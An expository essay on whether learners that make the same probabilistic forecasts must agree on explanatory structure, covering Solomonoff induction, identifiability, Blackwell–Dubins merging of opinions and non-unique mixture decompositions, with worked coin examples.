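# Same Forecasts, Different Explanations: Whether Learners That Predict Alike Also Agree on Structure

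## Predicting alike and explaining alike

Two learners can make exactly the same predictions and still disagree about how the thing they predict comes about. For example, one learner might predict the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 by squaring each term's position, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 for the fifth term. Another might add up the odd numbers, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25. They will agree on every term, because n² exceeds (n − 1)² by 2n − 1, which is the nth odd number. But the first learner can find the thousandth term with a single multiplication, while the second has to add up the first thousand odd numbers.

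If two learners agree on their forecasts, meaning the probabilities they give to future observations in light of past ones, how far must they also agree on explanatory structure, meaning whatever each uses to produce those forecasts? That structure might be a program, a set of hidden variables, a causal graph or the internal state of a neural network. Philosophers discuss this question as the underdetermination of theory by evidence, and statisticians as a problem of identifiability. The answer depends on the kind of structure and on how strictly one defines "agree".

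### Forecasting one observation at a time

The question is usually studied in sequence prediction, where observations arrive one by one and the learner gives a probability to every possible value of each observation before seeing it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor simply as a rule that takes any finite string of past observations and returns a distribution over the next one. The paper works with bits, which loses little generality because most other kinds of data can be coded in bits.

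A Bayesian learner gets its probabilities from hypotheses, each of which is a probability distribution over whole observation sequences. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give the examples of a fair coin, where heads has probability one half whatever came before, and an ordered deck of cards, where the cards already on the table determine the next one with certainty. They add that people tend to imagine some meaningful mechanism behind a hypothesis, but that the theory doesn't need one. In this sense the two squares learners hold the same hypothesis, the one that puts probability 1 on the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, because the definition leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

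The learner begins with a prior: a weight for each hypothesis, with all the weights adding up to one, which expresses its confidence before any data come in. To forecast, it averages over the hypotheses using these weights. The result is a mixture,

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x),$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to the sequence $x$ and $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of $\nu$. After each observation the learner multiplies every weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales so that the weights again add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.

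Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, either that it is fair or that it lands heads three times in four, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Its forecast for heads is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. If the coin lands heads, the weights become 0.25/0.625 = 0.4 for the fair coin and 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 for the biased one, and the forecast of heads on the next flip rises to 0.65.

A predictor and a probability distribution over sequences are two forms of the same object. The product of a predictor's successive forecasts is the probability of the whole sequence, and dividing the probability of a sequence extended by one symbol by the probability of the original sequence gives the forecast for that symbol. Sterkenburg notes that this match requires every finite sequence to have positive probability. A mixture over a thousand hypotheses is therefore itself a single distribution,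 and could serve as one hypothesis in another mixture.

### Programs as hypotheses

This leaves open which hypotheses to include, and with what weights. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer that aims at complete generality: let in everything a computer program could produce, and weight it by the length of the program. The proposal requires a universal machine, which is a computer that can run every program once someone has translated the program into its code. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, a 2025 paper, writes the resulting probability of a sequence $x$ as

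$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over all programs $p$ that make the universal machine $U$ print something beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Hutter, in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), reads the same quantity as the chance that the machine prints $x$ when its input is random. The two readings fit because a string of coin flips begins with some particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$.

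Short programs dominate this sum. A program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much, which people often cite as a formal version of Occam's razor. (Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, and its defenders treat it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.) For the squares, the sum includes both the multiplying program and the adding program, and both add weight to 25 as the next number. The forecast depends only on the total weight behind each continuation, so it doesn't matter how that weight is divided between multiplying and adding.

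It would matter to anyone who wanted to know which program is simplest, because the answer can depend on the machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for multiplication, "print n times n" is probably the shorter program. On a machine that can only add, that program has to spell out multiplication as repeated addition, while keeping a running total of odd numbers takes little extra code. The machine acts as a description language, the code in which one writes hypotheses and measures their length, so two learners with different description languages can disagree about which account of the same four numbers is simpler.

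The disagreement is limited because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translator, so changing machines changes the length of a sequence's shortest description by at most a constant. This is the invariance theorem. Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. If one fixes two machines and then lets the sequence grow, the difference per observation shrinks towards zero, but for any sequence fixed in advance, one can choose two machines that give it complexities as far apart as one likes. For a sequence as short as 1, 4, 9, 16, the constant dominates. He also compares calling a sequence simple without naming a description language to calling it probable without naming a distribution.

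### Four kinds of agreement

With this much in place, one can pull apart four things that "the two learners agree" might mean.

Two learners may agree on a forecast of what they will observe even though one is certain that a coin is fair and the other gives equal weight to two possibilities, that it lands heads three times in four or one time in four. Both forecast heads with probability 0.5 on the first flip. After a single head, the first learner stays at 0.5 and the second moves to 0.625. Learners can therefore agree on one forecast, or on all their forecasts so far, by coincidence, and disagree after the next observation.

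A second kind is agreement on the distribution that generates the observations. The two coin learners never agreed on it, since the first gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4 and the second gives 5/16. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that a learner can predict well without first identifying the correct distribution. There are also theorems on when the forecasts of different mixtures converge despite different priors.

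Learners that agree on a distribution may still disagree about the mechanism that produces it, as the squares learners do. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a statistical example. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero and tails otherwise. The observer sees only these reports. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a learner who thinks μ and σ are both 1 and a learner who thinks both are 5 will each give heads a probability of about 84 per cent. No number of flips would show which learner is right.

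The remaining kind is agreement on what would happen under intervention, when someone sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its ordinary causes. A body falling from rest covers 1, 3, 5 and 7 units in successive equal intervals, so its total distance at each tick of a suitable clock is again a square: 1, 4, 9, 16. Both learners forecast this perfectly. Suppose that at the fourth tick somebody moves the body from 16 down to 20 without changing its speed. It falls nine more units in the next interval and reaches 29. The adding learner predicts this if it treats its procedure as a description of the fall, but the multiplying learner, which uses only the clock, still predicts 25.

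Interventions can also change the hidden variables. If someone adds 1 to μ inside the simulated coin, the learner who believed the values were 1 and 1 now forecasts heads 98 per cent of the time, and the learner who believed they were 5 and 5 forecasts about 88. So whether two explanations are indistinguishable depends partly on which variables one can change. The same is true of cause and effect. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that for two standardised bell-curve variables with a linear relation, "the first causes the second" and "the second causes the first" fit passive data equally well.

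Plans, values and explanations refer to a model's inner variables. We plan to change the body's speed, care about the disease as well as the test result, and explain the heads by what goes on inside the computer. Passive evidence bears only on the forecasts, so two learners can agree completely about what they will see and still disagree about what to do, what to want and why things happen. Rathmanner and Hutter write that from a purely utilitarian point of view "only the predictions and not the models themselves are of importance". That seems right for a learner who only bets on the next observation, but not for one who also has to plan, value or explain.

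### The same up to what?

Whether two explanations are the same depends on which differences matter. Almost nobody, for example, wants to count two models as different merely because one numbers its variables from zero. There are several standards of sameness, from strict to loose.

1. The explanations are identical. For an ordinary coin with an unknown bias, the bias simply *is* the probability of heads, so learners with the same forecasts must hold the same bias.
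2. They are equal after relabelling: the same items under other names or in other units. Independent component analysis, a method for recovering separate source signals from recordings that blend them, ends up here. As *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes the result, the data fix the recipe for the blend up to a scaled permutation. Which source comes first, and at what volume, remains a matter of convention.
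3. They are equal after an invertible linear map: each learner's inner quantities are weighted sums of the other's, and one can undo the summing. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, treat a family of neural networks that includes many language models. Such a network turns an input into one vector and each possible output into another, and the inner products of these vectors determine the probabilities. Apply an invertible matrix to the input vectors and its inverse transpose to the output vectors, and every inner product stays as it was. Under a condition on how varied the vectors are, this is also the *only* freedom left when two networks give exactly equal probabilities. (Nearly equal probabilities do not suffice, as the same paper proves.)
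4. One is computable from the other, perhaps by a complicated function and perhaps in one direction only. A list of the speeds of all the molecules in a gas fixes its temperature, and the temperature does not fix the list. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study this grade for two agents who agree on the observables and use different latent variables, that is, variables in a model that nobody observes directly. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the other's.
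5. They are unrelated, in the sense that neither is computable from the other. Take two slightly noisy thermometers in one room. One learner explains the correlation between them by a hidden variable that just equals the first reading; another uses a hidden variable that equals the second. Odd as they are, both explanations reproduce the joint forecasts exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell use this very kind of latent variable in a proof. Yet noise prevents anyone from calculating one reading from the other.

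Where the squares learners fall on this scale depends on whether we compare their variables or their procedures. After n terms, the next odd number that the adding learner will use is 2n + 1, so a very simple formula converts either learner's variables into the other's. Their procedures still differ, since one multiplies and the other adds. Even an exact translation between two sets of variables may therefore leave out part of what someone meant by "explanation".

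Statisticians have made the idea of grades precise. In the strict sense, a family of models is identifiable if no two different parameter settings give the same distribution over observations. *Identifying through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (2019) states the relaxed version, in which settings that give the same distribution need only be equivalent under some equivalence relation chosen in advance. A structure is then identifiable up to a transformation when the forecasts determine it except for that transformation. The simulated coin is identifiable up to a common rescaling of μ and σ, and setting σ to 1 makes it identifiable in the strict sense.

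Identifiability depends on which models count as equivalent. If giving the same forecasts is enough, every model is trivially identifiable, so *ICE-BeeM* asks for an equivalence class narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that identifiability is a property of the family of models, not of the estimation method, so a better algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable family identifiable. Stronger assumptions sometimes can. If the hidden sources in a blend all follow bell curves, one can rotate them into new sources, each a mixture of the old ones, without changing the distribution of the data. If the sources are instead independent and do *not* follow bell curves, such rotations are ruled out, and only the sources' order and scale remain undetermined.

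## When two learners' forecasts converge

Ada, the learner from the earlier example, thinks that a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. Ben considers the same two possibilities but gives the fair one a weight of 0.99. On the first flip, Ada forecasts heads with probability 0.625 and Ben with 0.5025. Suppose the coin is biased, and 15 of the first 20 flips come up heads. Ada's forecast is then 0.733 and Ben's 0.530, so they are further apart than when they started. But each flip multiplies the odds of "biased" against "fair" by the same factor for both of them, 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. After 100 flips with 75 heads, these factors multiply to about 480,000, which far outweighs Ben's initial odds of 99 to 1 in favor of "fair". Both now forecast heads with a probability within 0.0001 of 0.75.

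### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that forecasts merge in this way under much weaker conditions, which do not require the learners to share a list of hypotheses. Let P and Q be the probability distributions that two learners give to infinite sequences of observations. An event is a set of such sequences, for example all those in which the third flip is heads, or all those in which the share of heads tends to one half. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P.

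The theorem also needs a measure of how far apart two sets of forecasts are. The usual one is total variation distance, which Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For one flip of Ada and Ben's two possible coins, the distance is 0.25. For two flips it is 0.3125, because the probability of two heads is 0.5625 with the biased coin and 0.25 with the fair one. Over the infinite future the distance is 1, because the share of heads tends to three quarters with probability one if the coin is biased and with probability zero if it is fair.

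Blackwell and Dubins showed that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then

$$\sup_E \big|\,P(E \mid x_1 \ldots x_t) - Q(E \mid x_1 \ldots x_t)\,\big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with Q-probability one, where $x_1 \ldots x_t$ are the observations so far and E ranges over all events. This is a strong kind of agreement, since a single number bounds the disagreement about every future event at once, including events that nobody could check in a finite time.

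The theorem's guarantee holds with Q-probability one, so its meaning depends on what Q is. If Q is the process that generates the data, a learner with distribution P will almost surely come to forecast accurately. If Q is another learner's opinion, the theorem shows only that this learner believes the two sets of forecasts will converge, a point Vovk (2024) makes about the Bayesian reading in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*. Suppose Ada is now certain that the coin is fair, while Ben gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. Ben has ruled out nothing that Ada allows, so Ada is certain that his forecasts will converge to hers. But Ben thinks there is an even chance that the coin is biased, in which case Ada will go on forecasting 0.5 forever and he won't. Both learners expect to agree only when each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

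Absolute continuity is also necessary for merging if P gives positive probability to every finite sequence. Under that condition, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) prove in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that if P merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. To see why, suppose P gives some event probability zero and Q gives it one in a hundred. No observation can raise P's probability for the event above zero. But with Q-probability one, Q's probability for the event approaches one whenever the event holds. So with Q-probability of at least one in a hundred, the difference between the two learners' probabilities for the event approaches one, the largest possible.

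The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, a standard foundation for subjective probability, don't require this, and Pomatto and colleagues show that learners who satisfy them can disagree forever even if their initial opinions are compatible. Without countable additivity, two opinions can assign the same probability to every finite sequence and still differ about events that depend on the entire infinite future. Each opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to the average of the two, but no finite run of data favours one over the other, so the average never merges with either. Countable additivity rules this out because the probabilities of finite sequences then determine all the others.

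### Agreeing about the next observation

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a less demanding notion, weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next observation, or the next few. Suppose Ada is still certain that the coin is fair, and Ben now spreads his prior evenly over every possible bias between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, Ben's forecast of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.480 after 48 heads in 100 flips and 0.499 after 4,990 heads in 10,000. If the coin is fair, Ben's forecast converges to Ada's 0.5 with probability one.

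Yet their total variation distance stays at 1 throughout. Ada gives probability one to the event that the share of heads tends to *exactly* one half. Ben gives it probability zero, even after a billion flips, because his prior puts no weight on any single bias. If he had reserved even a millionth of his prior for an exactly fair coin, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem would apply, and he would in time agree with Ada about this event. So learners can agree ever more closely on each next flip and still disagree completely about the long run.

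Both notions so far depend on a condition that learners may narrowly fail to meet. Vovk imagines two forecasters who agree perfectly except about two events. For each event, one forecaster sees a one-in-a-million chance and the other considers it impossible, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to them. Vovk replaces absolute continuity with a betting game. A player called Sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster and may buy tickets, at that forecaster's stated probabilities, that pay out if particular observations follow. Sceptic may never go into debt, and discredits a forecaster by growing rich without limit at that forecaster's odds. Vovk constructs a strategy that guarantees, on every sequence, that either the two sets of forecasts converge in total variation or Sceptic discredits at least one of the forecasters.

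The strategy exploits the disagreement between the forecasters. Suppose Ada forecasts heads with probability 0.5 and Ben with 0.75. Sceptic bets against each of them in the direction of the other's forecast, with payoffs proportional to the square root of the other's probability for the outcome divided by their own. If the coin lands heads, Sceptic's capital rises by 27 per cent against Ada and falls by 15 per cent against Ben. If it lands tails, the capital falls by 27 per cent against Ada and rises by 46 per cent against Ben. Either way, the product of the two capitals grows by 7 per cent. After 100 flips with the same disagreement, the product has grown more than 1,000-fold, so Sceptic's capital against at least one of them has grown at least 32-fold.

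This argument gives exact numbers at every finite time for forecasts of the next observation. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) gives strategies under which a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two capitals equals the total divergence between the forecasts so far. Vovk knows of no comparable result for forecasts of the whole future, where all the theorems concern only the limit.

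### A bound on total disagreement

Solomonoff's predictor M comes with a bound of this finite kind. Up to a constant factor, M is a mixture in which every computable distribution μ has a prior weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on the chosen machine. Take M to be that mixture. (The constant factor would only add a fixed number of bits to what follows.) A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every finite sequence x,

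$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

This is dominance: M gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Dominance implies absolute continuity, since an event with positive probability under μ must also have positive probability under M. It is in fact a stronger condition, and it buys a bound. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 \frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \le K(\mu).$$

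Sterkenburg presents this as a limit on regret. At each step, a predictor's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and 1/4 adds two. Its total penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. So M's total can exceed that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, for any sequence of any length.

The remaining step is to average over the sequences that μ generates. The expected extra penalty at step t, given the past, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts,

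$$d_t = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})\, \log_2 \frac{\mu(a \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})}{M(a \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})},$$

where a ranges over the possible next observations. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecasts coincide. Adding up the steps and applying the regret bound gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu[d_t] \le K(\mu).$$

If an infinite series of non-negative numbers has a finite sum, its terms shrink to zero. So M's forecasts approach those of μ, and the total shortfall is at most the length of one program.

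Suppose Ada and Ben use different universal machines, and the true distribution has a 10-bit program on Ada's and a 30-bit program on Ben's. Ada then gives the truth a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand, and Ben gives it $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. Their total expected divergences are at most 10 and 30 bits, so Ben's bound is only 20 bits larger although his prior weight is about a million times smaller. Ada's expected divergence can therefore exceed 0.1 bit at no more than 100 steps, and Ben's at no more than 300. (If the truth is a fair coin, a forecast of 68 per cent for heads has a divergence of about 0.1 bit.) At all but at most 400 steps, both forecasts are close to the truth in expectation, and so to each other. For a tolerance of 0.001 bit, roughly the divergence of a 52 per cent forecast for a fair coin, the limits are 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

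This bound doesn't let us apply the Blackwell–Dubins theorem directly, because the theorem concerns proper probability distributions and M isn't quite one. Some programs stop printing after a while, so M's probabilities for the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, therefore rescales these probabilities before applying the theorem. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a finite sequence, so the rescaled M still dominates every computable μ. So if the data come from a computable distribution, then with probability one the rescaled predictors of any two machines merge with the truth in total variation, and hence with each other.

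### Where the guarantees stop

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that for each pair of Solomonoff's predictors there are some sequences on which their forecasts never converge. The regret bound holds on every sequence and keeps the two predictors' total penalties within a constant of each other, but two forecasters can do equally well while disagreeing forever. For example, if one always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other always gives it 0.6, the second gains about 0.26 bits relative to the first on every head and loses about 0.32 on every tail. These gains and losses cancel when heads come up 55 per cent of the time. In this example, a bettor using Vovk's strategy would grow rich against both forecasters.

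Every computable distribution assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which the forecasts of Solomonoff's predictors do not converge. The set contains no computable sequence, because M learns every computable sequence. So one can ignore these sequences if nature generates data only by computable processes, including random ones. Sterkenburg calls that stance hard to evaluate.

Short sequences are more troubling in practice. Neth considers a learner who has seen ten zeros. On one machine, the shortest program that fits may be one that prints zeros forever, while on another, built to favour odd patterns, it may be one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Both programs predicted the first ten symbols perfectly, so those symbols don't change the odds each machine initially gave them, and the two learners can make opposite forecasts for the eleventh. The bound allows this. A total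 of 30 bits over ten steps would let a learner give the correct symbol a probability of only 1/8 every time, at 3 bits a step.

The bound also doesn't determine when the bad steps occur, so the 100 steps at which Ada may be off by more than 0.1 bit need not be the first 100. In general, no computable schedule can guarantee how quickly M's errors shrink. Suppose the sequence is all ones. The probability that M gives to a zero after n ones can't be much smaller than $2^{-K(n)}$, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for n, because a program that prints n ones and then a zero needs little more than a description of n. Most large numbers have long descriptions, but some enormous ones, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short ones, and at those positions M gives a zero a relatively high probability.

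Suppose someone claims that M's probability for a zero will eventually stay below some computable schedule that decreases to zero. A program can describe the first position at which the schedule falls below $2^{-k}$ using only the schedule's rule and the number k, which takes roughly $2\log_2 k$ bits. M's probability for a zero there is then at least of the order of $1/k^2$, which is far above $2^{-k}$ once k is large. So M's probability exceeds the schedule infinitely often. If a learner is certain from the start that the sequence is all ones, a universal learner's forecasts will converge to hers, but she can't put a computable limit on how long this takes.

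All of these results concern forecasts along the history that actually unfolds. Suppose that after many ones Ada and Ben each give a zero a probability of one in a million. If a zero came, Ada would give 90 per cent to a second zero and Ben would give 10 per cent. Their probabilities for "two zeros next" are therefore 0.9 and 0.1 in a million, so this disagreement adds less than a millionth to their total variation distance. As long as the ones continue, that distance can shrink towards 0 while Ada and Ben disagree as much as before about what would follow a zero. Their disagreement matters to anyone considering an action that would lead to a zero.

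### Approximations that need not agree

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually respond to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that forecasts from different machines converge. When critics object that M is uncomputable, defenders usually reply that one can approximate it, for instance by searching for programs only up to a time limit. Neth argues that these replies undermine each other, because computable approximations based on different machines need not converge.

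His argument starts from a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time by calculating p's forecast and choosing a symbol to which p gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because p is, but p gives it probability zero, since each symbol at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. Another computable predictor may well give the sequence positive probability, and then absolute continuity fails between the two.

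Neth's example uses a predictor that forecasts 0.5 at every step, for which Putnam's construction can produce the sequence of all zeros. Suppose Ada uses this predictor, while Ben gives half his weight to it and half to the hypothesis that the sequence is all zeros. If every observation is a zero, Ben's forecast of another zero is above 0.999 after ten observations, while Ada's stays at 0.5. Absolute continuity fails here because Ben gives positive probability to a sequence to which Ada gives probability zero. Neth draws on a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, who proved that whenever absolute continuity fails in this way, the learner with the wider set of possibilities must give positive probability to *polarisation*, in which the total variation distance between the two learners' probabilities tends to 1 as they share more evidence. In this example, Ben gives polarisation a probability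 of one half.

If all acceptable approximations had to rule out the same events, their forecasts would merge. But Neth points out that they would then all rule out some computable sequences in advance, and M was appealing because it rules out none. Sterkenburg adds that requiring a method to approximate Solomonoff's does very little to restrict which methods qualify, because for *any* computable prediction method one can choose a universal machine and finite limits under which it counts as an approximation.

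How serious this problem is depends on which sequences one expects to meet. The argument shows that two approximations *may* fail to converge, but gives no reason to think that they usually fail. If both give positive weight to the distribution that generates the data, both dominate it and their forecasts merge as before. So for learners that can actually exist, agreement in the limit depends on overlapping assumptions, which the universality of M doesn't provide.

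### What the theorems range over

Even when every condition holds, merging is agreement about events, which are sets of observation sequences. Liang contrasts this with learning a parameter, using a coin of unknown bias. By one theorem, a learner who watches enough flips will come to know the bias. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, two learners will come to agree about all future flips, for example about whether more than half of them will be heads, or whether the share of heads will tend to one half. For an ordinary coin the two kinds of result nearly coincide, because the bias is the long-run share of heads, which an observer of the whole infinite sequence could calculate.

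However, the theorem about learning the bias assumes a strictly identifiable parameter, and the simulated coin's μ and σ are not strictly identifiable. Two learners whose forecasts merge will agree on the ratio μ/σ. But "μ is 5" does not correspond to any set of sequences of heads and tails, so the learners can agree in the limit about every event and still keep their different initial opinions about μ.

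## One predictor, many sets of hypotheses

Observations also don't determine which hypotheses a learner is averaging. A set of weighted hypotheses determines one predictor, but many such sets can give the same predictor. Each of these sets is called a decomposition of the predictor.

*Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1997) illustrates this with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ben held this view when he forecast heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, which gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The obvious decomposition has one hypothesis for each bias, all weighted equally.

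But Ben's forecasts also define a single distribution over sequences, which can serve as the only hypothesis, with a weight of one. An urn that starts with one ball marked heads and one marked tails produces this distribution if each ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same kind. After h heads in n draws, the chance of heads is exactly (h + 1)/(n + 2), although the urn never had a fixed bias to discover. At the other extreme, every infinite sequence of heads and tails is a separate hypothesis that predicts each flip with certainty. The sequences that begin with two heads have a total weight of 1/3.

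So one learner can believe that the chance of heads is constant but unknown, another that it changes with every flip, and a third that the sequence was fixed from the start but is unknown. All three make the same forecasts after every history, so no sequence of flips favours one over the others.

Even learners who share a list of hypotheses and make the same forecasts can weight those hypotheses differently. Suppose the list for a coin is "fair", "biased" (heads three times in four) and "die", which means that someone rolled a die and took the fair coin on a 1 or 2 and the biased one otherwise. Ada gives "fair" and "biased" 0.5 each and "die" 0. Ben gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A third of Ben's 0.6 goes to the fair coin and two thirds to the biased one, so his forecasts are always the same as Ada's. Yet Ada thinks "fair" and "biased" are equally likely, while Ben thinks "fair" is three times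 as likely as "biased".

One could avoid this by banning hypotheses that are mixtures of others. That doesn't work for Solomonoff's predictor, because its list contains every hypothesis that a computer can approximate in a certain way, including mixtures.

### Solomonoff's predictor as a mixture

One can define M by feeding random bits to a universal machine, or as a mixture of hypotheses. The mixture covers every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, by computing ever better underestimates. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the two definitions give exactly the same class of predictors. Earlier authors had shown only that members of the two classes agree up to constant factors.

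To get from machines to mixtures, note that a program for a universal machine has two parts, a header that picks out some other machine and the input for that machine. Random bits produce a particular 10-bit header with probability $2^{-10}$, and whatever bits follow are random input to the machine it picks out. Grouping programs by header therefore gives

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(h_i)}\,\nu_i(x),$$

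where $\ell(h_i)$ is the length of the header for machine $i$ and $\nu_i$ is the distribution of that machine's output when its input is random. The $\nu_i$ cover the whole list of hypotheses. Leonid Levin had laid the ground for this in his 1971 thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), where he showed that one can generate any computable distribution by feeding random bits to a suitable process.

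Conversely, we can build a machine whose predictor is a given mixture. Suppose the mixture gives a particular hypothesis a weight of 0.375. Since 0.375 = 1/4 + 1/8, the new machine reserves one 2-bit and one 3-bit header for a machine that generates that hypothesis, and does the same for every other weight. The weights add up to at most one, so there are enough headers. The resulting machine is universal. The hypothesis with the short headers need not be simple in any ordinary sense.

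Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, shows that the random bits don't have to be fair. Suppose that each input bit is a 1 with probability 0.9. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of about 0.12, and the program 00 has a probability of 0.01, so the longer program counts for twelve times as much. Even so, if a universal machine yields a predictor with fair bits, another universal machine yields the same predictor with these loaded bits. The same holds for any computable source of bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

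He also proves that one can write each of Solomonoff's predictors as a mixture over the same standard list of hypotheses, fixed in advance, with computable weights that add up to one. The proof uses a device like Ben's die, giving every hypothesis a small computable weight and putting most of the rest on a single hypothesis, which is itself a mixture chosen to make up the difference. That hypothesis can have 99 per cent of the weight, or as close to all of it as one likes. By splitting a hypothesis up instead of lumping others together, one can also give any of these predictors weights that dominate every other choice of weights, up to a constant. Sterkenburg points out that this undercuts Hutter's argument that weights of $2^{-K}$ are the best ones because they have this property, since every predictor in the class has a decomposition with such weights.

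Whether the predictor M prefers simple programs depends on how M is written down. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states the usual view, that M "assigns high/low probability to simple/complex environments". Shorter programs do weigh more for a particular machine with fair bits, but M also has decompositions that put almost all the weight on one complicated hypothesis. Sterkenburg argues in his later paper that dominance makes the predictor reliable and doesn't depend on the representation, so it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

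I think this argument proves a little less than it may seem to, as the coin example shows. Ada and Ben's shared predictor gives every sequence at least half the probability that the fair coin gives it, and one half is the largest fraction for which this is true. The fraction is the same whether the weight on "fair" is 0.5 or 0.3. Solomonoff's predictor also has a largest such fraction for each hypothesis, and on a given machine it can't be small if the hypothesis has a short program. So in one sense the predictor favours hypotheses with short programs however it is decomposed, though this still depends on the machine.

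Not every dominant predictor is a Solomonoff predictor. For any program there is another that runs it until it has printed n symbols and then stops, so a Solomonoff predictor always loses a little probability at each step. Wood and colleagues take a dominant predictor and replace its first step with a fair coin flip that loses nothing. The new predictor still dominates every hypothesis on the list, up to a constant, but no universal machine yields it. Since the convergence proofs need only dominance, they ask whether the extra properties of Solomonoff predictors improve prediction.

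### Which rivals the data can remove

Within one decomposition, a learner can hope that the data will single out the right hypothesis. Let P be the distribution that generates the data and Q a rival. The posterior odds of Q against P are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio

$$r_t = \frac{Q(x_1 \ldots x_t)}{P(x_1 \ldots x_t)}.$$

If the coin is fair and the rival gives heads a probability of 2/3, each head multiplies the ratio by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3 and each tail by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. These factors average exactly one, so the average ratio stays at one. But a head and a tail together multiply the ratio by 8/9, and after 50 of each it is about 1/360. The average stays at one only because the ratio becomes very large in rare runs with unusually many heads.

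The likelihood ratio is never negative and its expected next value never exceeds its present one, so it converges with P-probability one. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) includes a proof that the ratio reaches a level c infinitely often with probability at most 1/c, so there is at most a 1 per cent chance that it keeps returning to 100 to 1 in favour of a false rival.

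Whether the limit is zero depends on how P and Q are related. They are *mutually singular* if some event has probability one under P and zero under Q. A fair coin and a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads are mutually singular, because their long-run shares of heads differ. *Algorithmic randomness and monotone complexity on product space* (2009) shows that the ratio tends to zero with P-probability one exactly when P and Q are mutually singular, and with P-probability zero exactly when P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

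The rival could instead give heads a 2/3 chance on the first flip only and treat every later flip as fair. Heads on the first flip then multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 4/3, and tails multiplies them by 2/3. Both hypotheses give every later flip the same probability, so the odds never change again. A learner who started at even odds will stay at a probability of 57 per cent for the rival after heads, or 40 per cent after tails. One who started at 99 to 1 in favour of the rival will still be at least 98 per cent sure of it after a billion flips.

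Some cases fall between these two. Suppose somebody picks the fair or the biased coin with equal probability, and the rival hypothesis is that the coin is certainly fair. If the biased coin is picked, the ratio tends to zero. If the fair coin is picked, the ratio tends to 2, because that pick has probability 1 under the rival and one half under the true hypothesis. So the data remove this rival with probability one half.

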